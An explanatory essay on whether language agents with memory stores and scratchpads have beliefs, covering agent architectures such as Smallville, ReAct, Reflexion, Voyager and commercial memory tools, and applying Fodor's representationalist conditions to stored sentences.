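# Do language agents with memory stores and scratchpads have beliefs?

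## What is a language agent, and what do philosophers mean by belief?

A language agent is a computer system in which an ordinary program repeatedly runs a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The program gives the model text, stores some of the text that comes back, and carries out actions that the model's output calls for, such as sending an email. Much of the stored text is plain statements about the world, and it affects what the system does later. For that reason some philosophers, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense of those words. Others reply that a sentence in a file need not be a belief any more than a sentence in a diary is. The dispute depends partly on how the agents work and partly on what a belief is.

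### Language models

A language model takes in text and assigns each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability given all the tokens before it, written P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). Given "The cat sat on the", an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the model assigns some probability to "mat", some to "banana", and so on for every token in its vocabulary. To produce longer text, a program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the lengthened text through the model again.

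The network's *weights* are its learned parameters, billions of numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how a training algorithm works through an enormous body of text, measures how far the model's predictions miss the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training on sample conversations and human rankings of answers turns this text-completer into something that can hold a conversation. The weights contain whatever the model has learned in training about Paris or photosynthesis, and they normally stay fixed while people use it.

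*Activations* are the network's temporary internal states as it processes a particular text. Each token enters as a list of numbers that encodes that token alone. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" may come to encode that a cat sat. The final layer turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

A language model's *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which proposes a common scheme for describing these systems, calls language models "stateless" because they carry no information over from one call to the next. A call does not change the model's weights, and its activations do not last, so no trace of it remains in the model. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program around it puts the earlier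 messages back into the context window at every turn. If the program leaves them out, they have no effect on the model's output probabilities.

### What the program adds

The program around the model is the *scaffold*, which some engineers call a harness, as in *Agentao* (2026). For example, on Monday afternoon Dana tells the agent that manages her calendar that Tuesday's budget meeting has moved from ten o'clock to three. The scaffold places her message in the context window, along with fixed instructions describing the available commands. The model generates a short reply to Dana, then a command to add a line to a file: "Tuesday budget meeting moved to 15:00." The model cannot write to a disk, so the scaffold finds the command in the output and adds the line. The model retains nothing after Dana closes the app.

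On Tuesday morning she asks for a taxi to the meeting. The new context window holds the fixed instructions and her request, but nothing about Monday. The scaffold searches the file for lines about the meeting and copies the one about three o'clock into the window. The model then generates some working: "Meeting at 15:00. Drive takes 25 minutes, allow 15 spare. Pick-up 14:20." It then generates a command for a taxi firm's booking service, which the scaffold sends.

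The file is the agent's *memory store*, text kept outside the model. Selecting the line and placing it in the context window is *retrieval*. The working is on the *scratchpad*, text that the model writes during a task for its own later use, including its written reasoning. Scratchpads help because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. As Millière and Buckner note, this lets a model solve problems with many successive steps that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. The booking service is a *tool*, an outside program that the scaffold can run when the model outputs a request for it.

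Commercial products follow the same plan. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. Claude requests the files it needs in its output, whereas in Dana's agent the scaffold does the searching. Either way, the agent acts at any moment on only part of what it has stored. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a design for such systems, gives two reasons why engineers do not copy everything into the context window. A raw log eventually outgrows the window, and even before that, the computation required for attention rises with the square of the text's length.

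Builders of agents borrow much of their vocabulary from psychology. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides stored text into "episodic" memory, for records of past events, and "semantic" memory, for facts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville, describe files that record an agent's "beliefs, desires, plans, and observations". Labeling a file "beliefs" does not show that it contains beliefs. A programmer could rename the file "notes", and the agent would behave exactly as before as long as the name did not appear in its context window. To find out whether the contents are beliefs, we need an account of belief.

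### Belief and desire

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does, where "I believe so" often signals doubt and "I believe in it" signals faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, even something as dull as that they have heads or that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Belief is a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. Desire is a propositional attitude too, but unlike a belief, a desire is not mistaken just because its proposition is false.

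Everyday explanations of action use belief and desire together. In *Belief*, an article for an encyclopedia of cognitive science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would have no reason to go to the fridge.

The *content* of Sydney's belief is what it represents, namely that there is beer in the fridge. Its *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, presumably some pattern in her brain. A note on the fridge door that reads "beer inside" has the same content but a different vehicle, ink. The note has only *derived content*, which means that its marks represent something because people use them that way. On most views, the content of Sydney's belief is not derived, since her belief is about beer whether or not anyone reads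 her brain. Entries in a memory store are made of English words, so it is reasonable to suspect that their content is derived too.

Content alone does not make a state a belief. Sydney might merely wish that there were beer in the fridge, and her wish would have the same content as the belief. The two differ in *functional role*: what typically causes a state, how it interacts with her other mental states, and what it causes in turn. The wish lacks the belief's causes and effects. Seeing the bottles produces the belief, and finding an empty shelf removes it. If she also believes that her guests will want beer, she concludes that she need not go to the shop. When she wants a beer herself, the belief leads her to go to the kitchen.

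While Sydney is at work and not thinking about the fridge, she still believes there is beer in it. This is a *standing* belief. When she thinks of the beer at six o'clock, the belief becomes *occurrent*, or active in her present thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common "warehouse" picture, on which a standing belief is a stored representation that becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves it for reasoning or planning. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the context window in similar terms, as a working memory with longer-term storage elsewhere. This similarity accounts for much of the appeal of calling stored text belief, but not every theory of belief accepts the warehouse picture.

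### Theories of belief

*Representationalism* is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the functional role of belief. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender, thought of these representations as sentences in an inner "language of thought". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply his conditions for belief to stored text. Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects representationalism, grants in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant view.

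*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and perhaps feel as if it were true. On this view, Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge if she would go there when she wanted one, tell a guest to look there, and be surprised to find none, regardless of what inside her produces these dispositions.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. For Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system is justified only if doing so makes its behaviour simple to predict, when predicting it from physics or from knowledge of the system's design would be very complicated. He accepts that a good enough chess computer would qualify. Interpretationism, too, places no condition on what the system is like inside.

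*Functionalism* is the view that a state is a belief because of its functional role, whatever it is made of. It is compatible with the other theories: a representationalist can add that an inner sentence plays the role, and dispositionalism can be read as a version of functionalism that considers only a state's effects, not its causes. How much internal structure matters depends on where functionalists get their description of the role. Some take it from common sense, while psychofunctionalists take it from the empirical science of human thinking. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that, on the psychofunctionalist view, language agents may lack beliefs because they are built so differently from humans.

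So representationalists and psychofunctionalists need to look inside an agent to decide whether it has beliefs, while dispositionalists and interpretationists can in principle decide from what it does and would do. Mandelbaum and Ballarini recall that most of the classic literature granted beliefs to thermostats and chess computers only on a strongly dispositionalist view or in a borrowed sense. Language models complicate this because they may contain representations complex enough to satisfy stricter theories as well.

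None of these theories, as stated, requires a belief to be conscious. Sydney keeps her belief about the fridge through a dreamless night. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that humans could plausibly know that an advanced alien species had beliefs while remaining unsure whether it had any conscious experience. Other philosophers tie belief to consciousness. John Searle, in a passage from 1992 that Kriegel quotes, claimed that only a being capable of conscious states about the world can have states about the world at all. He accepted that beliefs can be unconscious but held that each must be able to become conscious, which would rule out beliefs in any system that could never be conscious of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* discusses a similar view, that whatever a mental state is about depends in some way on conscious experience. Declan Smithies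 identifies believing with feeling conviction or being disposed to feel it, and Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. On such views, nobody can settle whether agents fully have beliefs without first settling whether they are conscious, whereas the theories in wider use allow the two questions to be answered separately.

### Four things that might be the agent's belief

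Did Dana's agent believe on Tuesday that the meeting was at three? The question could be about any of four things.

It could be about the sentence stored in the agent's memory file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this option, holding that the best candidate for an agent's believing something is its having a declarative sentence with that content in its memory store. The sentence stays there overnight, as a standing belief should, and anyone with access to the file can read it.

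The question could be about the line in the scratchpad. The agent writes "Meeting at 15:00" there on Tuesday morning while working out a pick-up time, and the line is lost when the task ends unless the scaffold saves it. If this line is a belief, it resembles an occurrent one.

A third candidate is a state inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that a model's activations, as distinct from the text it produces, refer to things in the world and can be true or false. While the model processes the retrieved line, some pattern in its activations may represent the meeting as being at three. The model's weights last much longer and might hold standing beliefs about Paris, on which Dana's agent has no notes. They can't hold beliefs about Tuesday's meeting, because training ended before Dana moved it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model's place in the agent to that of the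 cerebral cortex in a human being. Because the model is only part of the agent, its internal states are not automatically the agent's beliefs.

The last candidate is a pattern in the behaviour of the model, scaffold, store and tools together. The agent books the taxi for 14:20, would answer "three" if Dana asked, and would turn down another invitation for that hour. Dispositionalists and interpretationists look for belief in such patterns. These patterns can also cover things the file doesn't record, such as the fact that the meeting is not at midnight.

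The four usually agree, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can differ. On Monday, just before the scaffold adds the line to the file, the agent can already give the right time although it has no stored sentence. Suppose that on Tuesday Dana asks for a taxi to "the finance thing". The search misses the new line, which gives the time as three o'clock, and finds an old calendar entry for ten, so the taxi arrives at 9:20. If the stored sentence is the belief, the agent believed that the meeting was at three and failed to recall it, as people sometimes do. If we judge by its behaviour that morning, it believed that the meeting was at ten.

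## How does stored text come to steer what an agent does?

Dana's taxi came at 9:20 because a search retrieved the wrong line from a file. Every agent with a memory store needs a way to choose what to store and what to read. The designer can fix these choices in advance, the program can compute them each time, or the language model can make them through the text it generates.

Most of the philosophical argument concerns the system described in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), in which twenty-five characters live in Smallville, a town in a simple video game. The characters ran on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, a far weaker model than those of 2026, and simulating two days of town life took several days and cost thousands of dollars. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still select memories with the Smallville scoring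 scheme. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) uses similar importance ratings and weighted retrieval in its simulated social events.

Park and colleagues warn that their descriptions of a character inviting someone or going somewhere are shorthand and do not imply genuine agency. The following account uses such language in the same way.

### From observation to action in Smallville

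Each character begins as a paragraph of English that the researchers wrote. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The scaffold splits the paragraph at its semicolons and enters each phrase in John's memory store as a separate item. John's store therefore contains an opinion of Sam before the two have spoken in the game.

As the game runs, its server sends each agent short descriptions of the people and objects within a set distance. Most of these *observations* are mundane, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". The scaffold saves them all in a list called the *memory stream*, where each entry consists of a sentence, the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved. The scaffold never removes an observation, so after someone fills the refrigerator, the stream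 contains both the old sentence saying it is empty and a newer one.

The stream soon outgrows the context window, so the scaffold has to choose. It gives every entry m a score against a query q, which describes the current situation:

score(m, q) = α₁ · recency(m) + α₂ · importance(m) + α₃ · relevance(m, q)

The recency score is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the entry. It falls from 1 to about 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Each retrieval resets the score to 1, so a recently retrieved entry is more likely to be retrieved again.

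The language model rates each memory's importance as a whole number from 1 to 10 when the memory is first stored. The scaffold prompts it to rate the memory's "likely poignancy" and gives examples for both ends of the scale, brushing teeth for a 1 and a break-up for a 10. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

Relevance measures how similar the entry and the query are in meaning. The scaffold converts each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then treats the two lists as vectors a and b and takes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction.

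The scaffold rescales each of the three numbers to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. To do this, it subtracts the lowest value among the entries and divides by the gap between the lowest and the highest. Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1. The scaffold then puts the top-ranked entries into the context window until the available space is full.

Suppose Dana's agent used this formula, its file held only three sentences, and its context window had room for one of them. At nine on Tuesday morning, Dana asks either for a taxi to the budget meeting or for lunch. Each cell below gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

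| Stored sentence | Recency | Importance | Relevance to taxi | Relevance to lunch | Taxi score | Lunch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday budget meeting moved to 15:00." (last retrieved 16 hours ago) | 0.92 → 1.00 | 4 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | **2.33** | 1.33 |
| "Dana is allergic to shellfish." (400 hours ago) | 0.13 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** |
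| "Dana prefers a window seat on trains." (100 hours ago) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The model receives the sentence about the meeting if Dana asks for a taxi, but if she asks for lunch, that sentence stays in the file and doesn't affect the lunch order. The allergy reaches the model only because "lunch" is close enough in meaning to "shellfish". If she had asked for a table by the harbour on Friday, the sentence about the allergy might have scored too low, and the model would have chosen a restaurant without that information. The rescaling also makes every score depend on the rest of the file. A new entry with an extreme value on one measure stretches the range of that measure, which can reverse the ranking of two older entries that haven't changed.

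An agent with only observations generalises poorly. Asked which acquaintance Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, would spend an hour with, it picks Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour Klaus passes most often but hardly knows. Park and colleagues therefore added *reflection*. The scaffold adds up the importance ratings of the latest events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150, which happened two or three times a game day. It shows the model the 100 most recent entries and prompts it for three high-level questions that those entries could answer, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about. The scaffold then uses each question to retrieve entries, and the model generates general statements from them, citing the entries that support each statement.

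One reflection was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The scaffold stores each reflection in the memory stream with pointers to its evidence, and later reflections can build on it. When the Klaus agent can draw on reflections, it picks Maria, who also does research. The procedure doesn't check reflections against the game, so a mistaken one would be ranked for retrieval by the same criteria as an observation.

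The stream also stores plans. Without them, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch was sensible at each of those times. So each day the scaffold gives the model a summary of the character and of the day before, and prompts it for a plan in five to eight parts. The model then breaks the near future into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. To make the character summary, the scaffold periodically retrieves entries from the stream about the character's traits, occupation and sense of recent progress, and the model condenses them.

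At each step of the game, the scaffold gives the model what the agent has just observed and prompts it to choose between continuing the plan and reacting. When John's agent observes his son Eddy walking in the garden, the scaffold retrieves memories that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while thinking about it. The model generates a suggestion that John ask about the composition, a revised plan from that moment on, and John's opening line. To move a character, the model picks a building and then a room from the places that character has seen, and ordinary game code walks the character there. If the action uses an object, the model also generates the object's new state. For example, "making espresso for a customer" changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee".

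The designers thus settled most of the selection in advance by choosing the formula, the threshold and the first memories. The program stores every observation and calculates which entries to read. The model contributes ratings, reflections and plans, but it cannot initiate a lookup. Its questions steer retrieval only when the scaffold has started a reflection.

### How well the Smallville agents worked

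Park and colleagues first tested the design by interviewing the agents. They asked 25 questions about the agents' self-knowledge, memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections on others. A hundred participants each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its entire memory stream, and ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the agent with access to different amounts of the stream. A crowdworker who had also watched the replay wrote the fifth in the agent's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players in which a higher number means more wins.

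| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Agent with observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Agent with observations only | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent with no access to the stream | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. All four versions drew on the same two days of memories, accumulated by the full version, so they differed only in what the model could read during the interview. This is good evidence that the stored text changes the output. For example, the character Abigail described her acquaintance Rajiv's enthusiasm for poetry and artwork when the model could read her observations, but denied knowing him when it couldn't. The experiment is less informative about the separate parts, because no version kept the reflections without the observations. It also measured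 how believable the answers were, and a skilled novelist with access to the same memories could presumably write very believable answers for a character who believes nothing.

The second test measured whether news would spread among the agents. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez's memories mentioned a Valentine's Day party at her café, and only Sam Moore's mentioned that he was running for mayor. After two game days, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both. Thirteen, including Isabella, knew of the party, and eight, including Sam, knew of his candidacy. For each agent that said yes, the researchers found the conversation in its stream that had supplied the news. Over the same period, the share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Six of the 453 answers about other agents were made up.

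Twelve agents received invitations to the party and five came. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments, such as Rajiv's upcoming show. The other four expressed interest but had not planned to go.

For a guest to come to Isabella's party, the model had to receive her memory of the party while she was talking to a customer, the invitation had to be stored in the customer's memory stream, and the model had to receive that invitation when it planned the customer's day. Retrieval sometimes returned only some of the relevant memories. Tom's agent retrieved an intention to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party. He replied that he was unsure whether there was a party, but that he needed to discuss the election there "if one is happening".

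Other errors came from the model rather than the memory store. Yuriko's agent said that her neighbour Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the eighteenth-century economist that the model had learned in training. Isabella's agent rarely turned down other characters' suggestions for the party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later expressed an interest in English literature. Park and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative.

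### Thoughts, criticisms and skills

In ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), another design of the time, stored text lasts only as long as the task. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave a language model a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternate with commands and their results, and the model continued the pattern. They describe a thought as a special kind of action. An ordinary action, such as a Wikipedia search, returns an observation from outside, whereas a thought âₜ is only added to the end of the context cₜ, giving cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). The model's later output can depend on that thought, so a person can redirect the agent in the middle of a task by editing it.

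Yao and colleagues tried this with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on two tasks that require looking things up. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that need information from at least two Wikipedia passages, and in FEVER it judges whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |
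| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Thoughts only | 29.4% | 56.3% |

Adding thoughts to actions improved results slightly on both HotpotQA and FEVER, while adding actions to thoughts helped only on FEVER. In a hand-checked sample from HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with thoughts only and none of the failures with ReAct, which combines thoughts and actions. ReAct made reasoning errors more often, sometimes repeating the same thought and action in a loop.

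*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that interleaving reasoning with actions explains ReAct's success at planning tasks. It attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and in its experiments, substituting synonyms in the examples was enough to disrupt that performance. A written thought can therefore be in an agent's context without guiding its actions in the way it appears to.

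In ReAct, the designer writes the examples, and the model determines what to search for and what to write down. The program keeps the whole record in the context window until the task ends, so the agent needs no step to select what to read.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) gave an agent written notes on its earlier failed attempts at a task. The agent, often a ReAct agent, attempted the task, and an evaluator scored the attempt. After a failure, a language model received the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and generated a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The scaffold added this note to the context for the next attempt. One such note, quoted in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, reads "there is no dishwasher in kitchen".

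Shinn and colleagues tested the method on AlfWorld, a text game of household chores such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. Their evaluator could be a simple rule that triggered a criticism when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than thirty actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds of learning, while ReAct alone stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On HotpotQA, adding the criticism to a plain record of the last attempt improved performance by 8 percentage points over the record alone, so the agent gained from having the lesson put into words as well as from having the evidence.

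The model thus writes the criticisms, but the evaluator determines when. The program usually keeps one to three criticisms and puts all of them into the next prompt, without searching among them. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) reuses this design, also keeping at most three and dropping the oldest first.

Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, stores programs instead of statements. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes code to carry it out and revises the code in response to error messages and events in the game. A separate GPT-4 prompt is used to judge whether the task has succeeded. If it has, the scaffold adds the program to a skill library under a name such as "combatZombie". If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task. The library indexes each program by the embedding of a short description.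 For a new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best, and the model can use them to build new skills.

The library also saved time when the agent started again. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, in 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it succeeded in eleven and needed 26 to 36 rounds on average. ReAct and Reflexion agents completed none of the tasks.

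In Voyager, the model's verdict determines which entries the library keeps, and the surrounding code calculates which ones to read. Each entry is a program, such as one for fighting zombies. It can work or fail, but it cannot be true or false, so it is closer to a person's knowing how to swim than to a belief that the water is cold. Stored text can evidently steer an agent without being a candidate for belief.

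*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* fits all these designs into one scheme with four kinds of memory. *Episodic memory* stores events, and *semantic memory* stores facts. *Working memory* holds whatever the agent is using in the current round of decision-making, including what it has just observed, what it has retrieved, and its active goals. It can hold more than the context window because the scaffold builds each prompt from only part of it. *Procedural memory* covers how to do things, and includes both the model's weights and the agent's code. Reasoning turns the contents of working memory into new text, and learning writes to any of the other three, which count as long-term memory. In this scheme, ReAct has no long-term memory it can write to, while Voyager can write to procedural memory. Smallville's agents store observations in episodic memory and reflections in semantic memory.

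*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* lets the designer decide who can write to each memory store. In its example of a shop assistant, the agent can add to its record of a customer's purchases but can only read the list of items for sale. The paper also warns that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is riskier than letting it add facts, because the changes can introduce bugs or subvert the designers' intentions.

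The labels describe the designs only loosely. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* classifies Reflexion's criticisms as semantic memory, while *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses the same scheme and classifies them as episodic. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the scheme distinguishes facts from experiences but doesn't give them different rules for updating. It argues that a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas an experience should fade unless it turns into a lasting pattern of behaviour. In Smallville, for example, the note that Klaus is dedicated to his research loses recency at the same rate as a note that a library desk is free.

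### Agents that keep their own files

In 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* observed that researchers had focused on adding to memory and neglected changing and deleting its contents. Commercial agents now change and delete stored memories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still lists managing the agent's state as one of the scaffold's jobs, but in many current products the model's output determines much of what the scaffold stores and reads.

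When a developer turns on Anthropic's memory tool for Claude, the system automatically adds text to the context window instructing the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress, on the assumption that the context could be lost at any moment. So the designer decides that the model will check its memory, and the model's output determines which files it opens and what it writes in them.

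Unlike Smallville, the tool lets the model correct what it has stored. In the documentation's example, the model overwrites "Favorite color: blue" with "Favorite color: green". But the developer's application carries out each request and can refuse it. Anthropic recommends refusing requests that reach outside the memory directory and periodically deleting files that have gone unopened for a long time.

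Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of stored text in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The user writes instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and the model writes notes, called auto memory, on such things as build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. According to Anthropic, the model saves a note if the information would be useful in a future conversation.

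At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory, without scoring notes for relevance. A note further down isn't loaded then, even if it is relevant to the task. Text that is loaded still isn't guaranteed to affect what the agent does. Anthropic describes both auto memory and the user's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that if two of the user's rules conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. To be certain of blocking an action, a user has to use a *hook*, ordinary code that runs before the action and can stop it.

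OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex, the company's programming agent, waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then turns it into memory files in the background. Developers can choose one model to extract material from each conversation and another to consolidate the results. Codex puts existing memories into later sessions, and the user can turn off the creation of memories, their use in later sessions, or both. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an additional feature that generates memories from captures of the user's screen, so the agent's files may contain sentences about things the user never told it.

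Even within a single task, the record can outgrow the context window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simple remedy in which the program clears the results of old tool calls by rule once the context passes a set size. Compaction is more selective. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. The developer decides when this happens and can supply the instructions for the summary, but what the model writes determines what is kept. If the summary leaves out the reason for a decision, the agent continues without it. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for a testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a warning that guards against this loss by telling the model to save what it needs to memory before the summary replaces the original.

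OpenAI's compaction carries the important state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item that its documentation describes as "not intended to be human-interpretable". Anyone with access to Dana's file can read that the meeting is at three. If the information survived only in an encrypted item, the taxi could still come at 14:20, but Dana would have no readable sentence giving the meeting time.

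## Does a sentence in the memory store pass the representationalist test?

Dana's agent stores a sentence saying that her meeting is at three, and when the scaffold gives the model that sentence, the agent orders her taxi for the right time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a sentence used like this is a belief even under representationalism, which requires an internal representation with the right functional role. They begin with representationalism because it demands more of an agent's inner workings than its main rivals do. If stored sentences pass this test, they reason, the agent will almost certainly pass the tests of dispositionalists and interpretationists, who can judge it by what it does and would do.

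### Fodor's three conditions

In 1987 Fodor argued that a psychological theory must postulate states that meet three conditions to count as a theory of beliefs and desires. The states must be *semantically evaluable*, which for a belief means that it can be true or false. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations that people implicitly rely on when they explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. For example, people who want something and believe that a certain action will get it tend to take that action unless they want something else more, and people who see rain come to believe that it is raining. The word "largely" allows for exceptions, since people forget things and act against their own plans.

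Applied to Smallville, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has beliefs and desires if it has states that meet Fodor's three conditions.
2. The sentences in a Smallville agent's memory stream can be true or false.
3. The presence of a sentence in the stream helps to cause the agent's behaviour.
4. The commonsense generalisations are largely true of these sentences.
5. So the agent has beliefs, and the best candidate for its believing P is its having a declarative sentence with the content P in its memory stream.

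Fodor's conditions concern theories, and a theory can posit beliefs in something that has none. It is hard to check whether humans have the states a theory posits, because nobody can read the sentences in a person's head. This is unusually easy to check for a Smallville agent, because researchers can read both its memory stream and the code that uses it.

Premise 2 seems correct, since "The refrigerator is empty" is either true or false. The note on Sydney's fridge door is also either true or false, even though its content is only derived. Whether the memory stream's content is also only derived is a separate dispute.

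Park and colleagues' interviews support premise 3, since the agents' answers depended on which entries the model could read. A sentence that the scaffold never retrieves has no effect, but Sydney's belief about the beer also has very little effect while she is at work. The relevant condition is that the sentence would make a difference in the right circumstances. This condition is weak, since a road sign also meets it.

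The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support it with the example of Isabella's Valentine's Day party. Her initial description included the goal of holding the party, the scaffold supplied that goal when the model made plans, and the agent invited people and asked what activities they would like. Someone who wanted to hold a party might well do the same. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that the agent invited every resident of Smallville, whereas Park and colleagues reported that only twelve agents received invitations. The agent did take up other characters' suggestions, as *AI Wellbeing* reports, but if chatbot training made it so agreeable, that behaviour is weak evidence about the sentences in its memory.

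The argument doesn't require the language model to have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that even if the model lacks robust representations of the world, the scaffold can store the model's outputs, and the stored text gives the whole agent such representations. They add that an agent's dispositions are much more regular than those of a bare model, which are often fleeting.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude from this that language agents satisfy Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English!" Fodor thought that people think in an inner code with innate basic concepts, not in English, and that psychologists would have to infer the code's existence from behaviour. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right, nobody has to infer an agent's code, because anyone can open the file and read it.

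### The belief box

Philosophers often explain Fodor's view with the picture of a *belief box*. If Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, she has an inner sentence to that effect in her belief box. If she only wants there to be beer in the fridge, the same sentence is in her desire box. As *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains, Fodor meant the box functionally, not as a region of the brain. A sentence is in Sydney's belief box if her mind treats it in the way characteristic of belief, for example by using it as a premise when she works out whether to go to the shop.

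Since the same sentence can be in either box, its wording can't make it a belief. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), by the same two philosophers, applies this to language agents, arguing that their stored sentences count as beliefs or desires because of the roles the agent's architecture assigns to them. If a Codex user stops the agent from using memories in later sessions but still lets it create them, the files contain the same sentences, but those sentences no longer affect what the agent does. By the belief-box standard, they have stopped being beliefs, at least until the user turns the setting back on.

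Fodor's picture has separate boxes for beliefs and desires, but Smallville's architecture has only one. Observations, reflections and plans all go into a single memory stream, and one formula ranks them for retrieval. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best candidate for desiring P is the sentence "You desire that P" in that same stream. The words "You desire that" therefore have to distinguish the desire from a belief, as a second box does in Fodor's picture. They can do this only if the model responds to them appropriately.

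When agents manage their own files, the model has to do even more to distinguish the sentences it should treat as true from those it shouldn't. Suppose Dana's daughter is writing a ghost story, and the agent saves her draft in the directory where it keeps its notes. One line reads "The dead captain walks the harbour at midnight." The scaffold stores and loads this line exactly as it does "Dana is allergic to shellfish." If the agent avoids shellfish but doesn't act as if the captain were real, the model must be treating the two lines differently, perhaps because of the file's name or the surrounding text.

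*AI Wellbeing* claims that the model's processing fixes the functional roles of the stored sentences, and that the agent's programmed architecture determines this processing. The second claim is too strong. The scaffold determines when the model receives a sentence and what instructions come with it, but what the model then does also depends on its weights. If a developer replaced GPT-3.5 with another model and kept the scaffold and stored sentences the same, the agent could act differently on those sentences. A stored sentence therefore has the role that is supposed to make it a belief only when combined with a particular model.

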